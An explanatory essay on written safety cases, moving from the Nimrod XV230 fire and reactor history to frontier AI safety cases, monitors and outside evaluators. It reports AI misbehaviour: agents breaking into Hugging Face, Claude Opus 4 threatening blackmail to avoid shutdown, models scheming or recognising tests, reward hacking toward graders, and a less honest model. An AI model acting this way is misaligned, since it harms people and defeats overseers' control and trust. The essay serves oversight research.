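A capability that is safe only under a developer's supervision may therefore be available without it a few months later. Supervision of the invented plant at the start lapsed 1% of the time. No outsider can require supervision of a downloaded model, so the relevant figure is the risk without supervision. Careful companies will add their own monitors, but the overall risk also depends on careless and malicious users.

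Mistakes are also harder to reverse once a model has been published. OpenAI locked away the main model's parameters within four days of the July alert and stopped all use of the model two days later. A developer that discovers a similar fault in a published model can release a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the existing copies.

The case for open release is serious. Outsiders can study a published model for as long as they like without a company's permission, and can publish their findings without letting the developer remove anything. This is much closer to a demonstration that doesn't require trust in the developer. A hospital or a small security firm can keep its data private by running such a model on its own computers. Open models also prevent a few companies from controlling who may use an important technology, and give defenders the same tools as attackers.

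Published models have an advantage over closed ones because a downloaded version stays the same, so researchers can build up years of experience with it, as airlines do with an aircraft. OpenAI, by contrast, had moved its developer documentation on to GPT-6.2 within months of releasing GPT-6 Astra, as the menu of *Building security review into your SDLC with Codex Security* shows. Supporters of open release also argue that only the extra risk should count, so withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help from another.

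These arguments are strongest for models well below the frontier, whose worst uses people already understand. They are weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous capability, because its release itself adds risk and nobody has had years to study it. Defenders also benefit from the release, but they need time to find and repair weak systems, while attackers can start that day.

A developer can at least test for general safety before publishing a model's parameters. Its staff can retrain a copy to remove the restrictions, give it good tools and measure the most harm it can do in a simulation. Like the TRIGA pulse, this test deliberately starts the accident. If the altered model proves much more dangerous than those already available, the company still has the only copy. Otherwise, if it proves no more dangerous, outsiders can repeat the experiment once they have the parameters.

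## Written safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

In a safety case, the manufacturer or operator of a system argues in writing that the system is acceptably safe, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept the argument. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator lists what every plant must have, such as a second pump. A safety case leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system, but they must explain why those precautions are enough.

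*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the arguments and evidence supporting it.

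### A worked example

A good safety case records its claim, argument and evidence, along with its defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the argument that connects them. The table gives an invented safety case for a household water heater.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary household use, the tank bursts no more than once in 100,000 years of operation |
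| Argument | The tank can burst only if the thermostat sticks on and the relief valve then fails to open. The thermostat sticks once in 100 years, and the valve fails 1 time in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Repair records for thermostats, and 3,000 bench tests of the valve without a failure |
| Defeater | The tests used new valves and clean water, but hard water leaves limescale that can block a valve |

Bench tests of new valves may not apply to old valves in people's homes, even though the arithmetic is correct and the evidence is genuine. The maker collects 300 valves from ten-year-old heaters in hard-water areas and finds that 6 are stuck. The valve's failure rate is therefore about 2%, and the tank bursts about once in 5,000 years. A million such heaters would have about 200 bursts a year instead of 10.

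The maker can fit a better valve or narrow the claim to heaters whose owners replace the valve every few years. The narrower claim would need evidence that owners do this. The maker should also check whether limescale makes the thermostat stick, because then the two failures would not be independent.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod with the serial number XV230 caught fire over southern Afghanistan, shortly after taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft. The crew tried to reach Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that the fire probably started like this:

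1. Fuel escaped during or soon after the refuelling, either as overflow from a tank or through a leaking pipe coupling.
2. It collected in a compartment near the root of the right wing.
3. A duct carrying air from the engines at around 400°C ran through the same compartment. Gaps in its insulation let the fuel touch hot metal and ignite.
4. The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

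The hazard had built up over twenty years. The original 1969 design put the duct near the fuel. In about 1979, engineers added a cooling system that used hot air from the duct in flight. During the Falklands War of 1982, the RAF modified the Nimrod to refuel in the air, and it made the modification permanent in about 1989.

The aircraft already had a completed safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

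BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, but it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not told its customer these proportions. The fire hazard from the hot duct was both open and unclassified. He also found that QinetiQ had approved the work without properly checking it, and that the Ministry's team had dealt with the remaining hazards without an adequate basis.

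One of the safety case's estimates was that fuel leaks were "improbable", meaning one or two in the life of the fleet. The RAF's inquiry found an average of 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. At that rate, the fleet would have 1,200 leaks in thirty years, at least 600 times as many as estimated. Most leaks were harmless, but anyone who checked the maintenance records could have seen that the estimate was badly wrong.

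Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. But the Nimrod could not refuel in the air for its first thirteen years in service, so those years provided no evidence about the danger that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave also thought that people should have taken a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 as a warning.

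### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to this kind of failure. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a hazard analysis, by contrast, engineers start by asking how the system could cause harm. Leveson also complained that there was little evidence about whether safety cases work better than other methods.

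A company's favourable safety case is evidence that an aircraft is safe only if the company would probably not have produced one for an unsafe aircraft. A regulator can get some indication of this by asking how often the company's safety cases have led it to redesign or abandon a product.

The usual remedy is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument. A company can give this work to people who gain nothing from approval, and leave unresolved doubts in the document for the regulator to see. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want the main safety claim of a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could overturn it. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and have since developed a stricter version.

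The remedy works only if somebody acts on the doubts. The Nimrod's hazard list included the fatal fire hazard two years before the accident, but people failed to follow it up. The procedure made that failure easy because it let a company call its work complete with 40% of the hazards open, though a defender of safety cases could still fairly blame the people involved.

### Three arguments that an AI system is safe

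AI developers and researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments the same year. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. It expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

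In another 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues classified the main arguments. The simplest is that the model cannot cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. To test this, evaluators give the model good tools and a series of tasks that lead up to the harmful project. If it fails the easier tasks, they can reasonably conclude that it would fail at the whole.

This argument stops holding as models become more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful project would take an expert 160 hours, that the best model can handle tasks of up to 10 hours, and that this limit doubles every four months. The limit would reach 160 hours after four doublings, so the argument would hold for about 16 months. If evaluators underestimated the model because they gave it poor tools, and it can already handle 40-hour tasks, the argument would hold for only about 8 months.

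Cyberattacks show how quickly this can happen. In late 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a template, cited by Feakins and colleagues, for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Once a model is capable of causing the harm, its developer can argue instead that safeguards prevent it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers do this when they don't fully understand a component. They define a region of safe operation and add a simple, separate device called a guard to keep the system inside it. An operator can monitor a reactor core this way with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Such a region is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model, because the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it. For example, a website's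 owner and a thief might both ask how to exploit a flaw in the site.

Bloomfield and Rushby complained that most companies' plans relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. The complaint is now partly out of date, because the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI described in 2026 are what Bloomfield and Rushby would call guards, although some of the monitors are themselves AI models.

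The remaining argument is that the model could do the harm but would not. Developers need this argument most when they give a capable model broad access to the outside world. It is the hardest to support, because it requires knowing how a model might come to behave badly. An engineer who claims that a metal part will not break can list fatigue, corrosion and overload, explain how each one works and test for it. AI researchers know some failure modes, such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. But they have no good reason to think that their list is nearly complete, and no theory that reliably predicts what behaviour a given kind of training will produce.

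Much of the early evidence on this question was poor. In 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaints that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The institute compared them to 1970s research in which excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had repeatedly changed the scenario to close off its other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a deliberate demonstration of the risk. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but a safety case also needs evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

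Training experiments are more informative. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, in which a new training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Either the model became less inclined to scheme or it became better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's later work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Researchers who understood how training changed the model could tell the two explanations apart. Without that understanding, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is only limited evidence that the model would not cause harm.

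### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI researchers test their models rigorously, but argue that what these researchers call safety cases omit most of the method. Aircraft engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one step. AI developers tend to finish a model, look for problems and argue that it is safe because they found none.

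A safety case in the established sense begins before training. Developers would record why they left certain data out, or why they avoided a design whose reasoning people could not read. They would keep a log of hazards and assign someone to deal with each one. Where a risk remained after all practical precautions, a named person would have to accept it or pay for more protection. The work would continue until the company withdrew the model. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this process, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

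Another question is who decides what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal has the same fault whether it ruins one customer's files or shuts down a hospital. If developers record the fault only when the damage could be enormous, they may miss smaller incidents that would help them understand it.

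Feakins and colleagues suggest applying a principle from British safety law to AI, including to risks of human extinction. The law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Judging this requires a rough idea of how much risk a precaution removes. AI developers have no service record from which to estimate this for catastrophes, so two honest companies could apply the principle and reach opposite conclusions.

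Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. By their account, software-related crashes of modern aircraft have happened because the safety requirements were wrong or incomplete, never because engineers failed to check that the software met its specification. In the two 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements for the MCAS software did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. An AI company that tests whether its model follows the rules is therefore checking the part that aviation already does well, and the rules themselves may still be wrong.

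A sound safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose AI model because its developer doesn't know who will use it or for what. Engineers find hazards by looking at where and how people will use a system, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many critical systems are built for trained operators. They conclude that the companies building products on a general-purpose model must do much of the work of finding hazards. But the proposal by Buhl and colleagues covers only the developers of the underlying models. If each side expects the other to look for hazards, nobody may study what happens when untrained people use the product.

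Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, has broader doubts about safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In a 2025 post he proposed that companies instead publish risk reports setting out the evidence on current dangers and the main faults in their precautions. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing badly made safety cases, since making a good one involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

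That is true, but it doesn't remove the incentive Greenblatt is worried about. A company needs its safety case to succeed before it can release a product, but it can write a useful risk report even if it concludes that the danger is too high. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. A safety case could have the same advantage if its readers saw the unresolved doubts as well as the conclusion.

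### OpenAI's proposal

In late September 2026, ten weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed new rules for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

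This concession is important because it implies that much of the evidence in one model's safety case may not apply to the next model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

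An automatic pause is a good precaution because it works even when the person on call is asleep. However, it would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the new rule does not protect against a wrong decision by someone who does respond. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff responded to an alert about the agents and decided that they did not need to stop the test.

thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the guidelines also call for dissent and for a review of the remaining risks. Dissenters would look for defeaters directly by writing "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. thezvi praises the list but would give vetoes to board members and technical staff too. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, since near misses are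 among the few failures a developer can safely learn from.

thezvi doubts that following the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Most of the list describes good practices, which are evidence of effort. A safety case also needs a claim specific enough to turn out false, such as a maximum rate at which agents escape from their sandboxes. The Indian Express notes a further limit, which is that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by the public.

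By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

### Who checks the case

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser has to actually examine the work, and that customers have to hear about any problems. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company and use some of its internal systems.

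Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company considers independent evaluation necessary. Anthropic can't publish all the information relevant to safety, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially valuable. Evaluators can see more of it and publish their conclusions. The public would then have to trust the evaluators instead of the company, so the evaluators' access and independence matter a great deal.

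Their terms vary. The table covers four of the arrangements, including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | Needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
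| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved for interviews | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. It can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

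The details of Anthropic's arrangements come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI has also given METR access, to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. It has given access to Goodfire too, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

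In September Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

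Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. This seems a serious gap, because the warnings before Three Mile Island were in memoranda that never reached the people who needed them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company that approves the investigators and chooses which staff they meet is not submitting to an independent investigation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

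Evaluators' freedom to publish was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. Trade secrets are a real concern, since an evaluator could carry valuable knowledge to a competitor, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

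Funding can compromise an evaluator too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. An unpaid evaluator may still hesitate to offend a company that decides whether to invite it back.

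A calculation shows how much these terms matter. Suppose that outsiders think there is a 30% chance of a serious flaw in a company's safeguards. An evaluator with full access would find such a flaw 80% of the time and always publish it. If this evaluator reports no flaw, the chance that one exists falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Now suppose that narrower access lets the evaluator find the flaw only 40% of the time, and that the company suppresses half of such findings. The flaw would then be reported only 20% of the time, and a clean report would reduce the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 26%. The right to disclose redactions helps readers tell whether the evaluator found nothing or was prevented from reporting what it found.

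### Proof at each threshold

Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits on AI, published later in the autumn, would also shift the burden of proof to companies. According to InfoCom, they would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put forward legislative proposals on the pace of AI development a few hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs.

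Requiring proof of safety before each threshold is similar to how regulators treat a new reactor, and it would help with safety arguments that go out of date. But it is hard to decide when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better.

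Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without an enforcer, each company would decide whether its own proof was good enough.

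### Reactor engineers and AI developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers are much further from a real safety case than such proposals imply. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody should use anything like current methods to build AI far more capable than people. They compare developers with reactor engineers, who had a theory of how their machine could fail and written operating limits.

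The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could use theory to work out where the danger began, why it began there, and how far they were from it. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started a chain reaction in which each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before. They knew that a small share of neutrons, about 0.65% in uranium, emerges seconds or minutes after fission. While the growth per generation stays below that share, the reaction depends on these late neutrons and grows slowly enough for people to control. Fermi's reaction grew by 0.06% per generation, less than a tenth of the limit, and its power took about two minutes to double. Above the limit, the power would have multiplied in a fraction of a second.

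Theory and written limits did not prevent Chernobyl. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, and on the night of the accident the crew had about 8. Nobody had properly explained to them that inserting the rods in this condition could briefly raise the power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the comparison worse for AI, because the reactor's engineers understood their machine far better than AI developers understand theirs and still lost control of it. AI companies now have written capability thresholds at which they promise to add precautions, but no theory shows how far those thresholds are from loss of control.

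One reply is that early reactor engineers also learned by operating. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down within about a day of starting because xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing neutrons. The designers had not allowed for xenon, but cautious engineers had left room for extra fuel, and adding it solved the problem. In 1955 a test melted part of the core of EBR-I, the predecessor of the Idaho reactor that later passed its shutdown tests. Engineers traced the power surge to fuel rods that bent inwards as they heated, and built the next core to prevent the bending.

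Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast is too sharp if it implies that the engineers understood everything in advance. But the physicists' theory, though incomplete, was good enough for them to identify xenon as the cause within days, partly because the reactor's recovery matched xenon's rate of decay. And neither failure could spread beyond the site or resist repair.

A more hopeful reply is that researchers can study AI failures in weaker models, where mistakes do less harm. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. This finding is a step towards a theory because it links a type of misbehaviour to a cause in training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such findings will carry over to models strong enough to escape human control. Testing a weaker model can't show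 what it would do if it could escape, and people may not be able to correct their mistakes once the first model can.

The disagreement depends on whether failures change gradually as models improve. Developers could test this by predicting, before they train a model, how often it will deceive users or exceed its permissions, and publishing the prediction for outsiders to compare with the results. Argonne's engineers did something similar with the EBR-II reactor, checking their calculations at each step as they raised it to full power. A run of accurate predictions would be good evidence that developers can use weaker models to predict how stronger ones will behave. It is discouraging that OpenAI found out only after training GPT-6.1 Astra that it was less honest than its predecessor.
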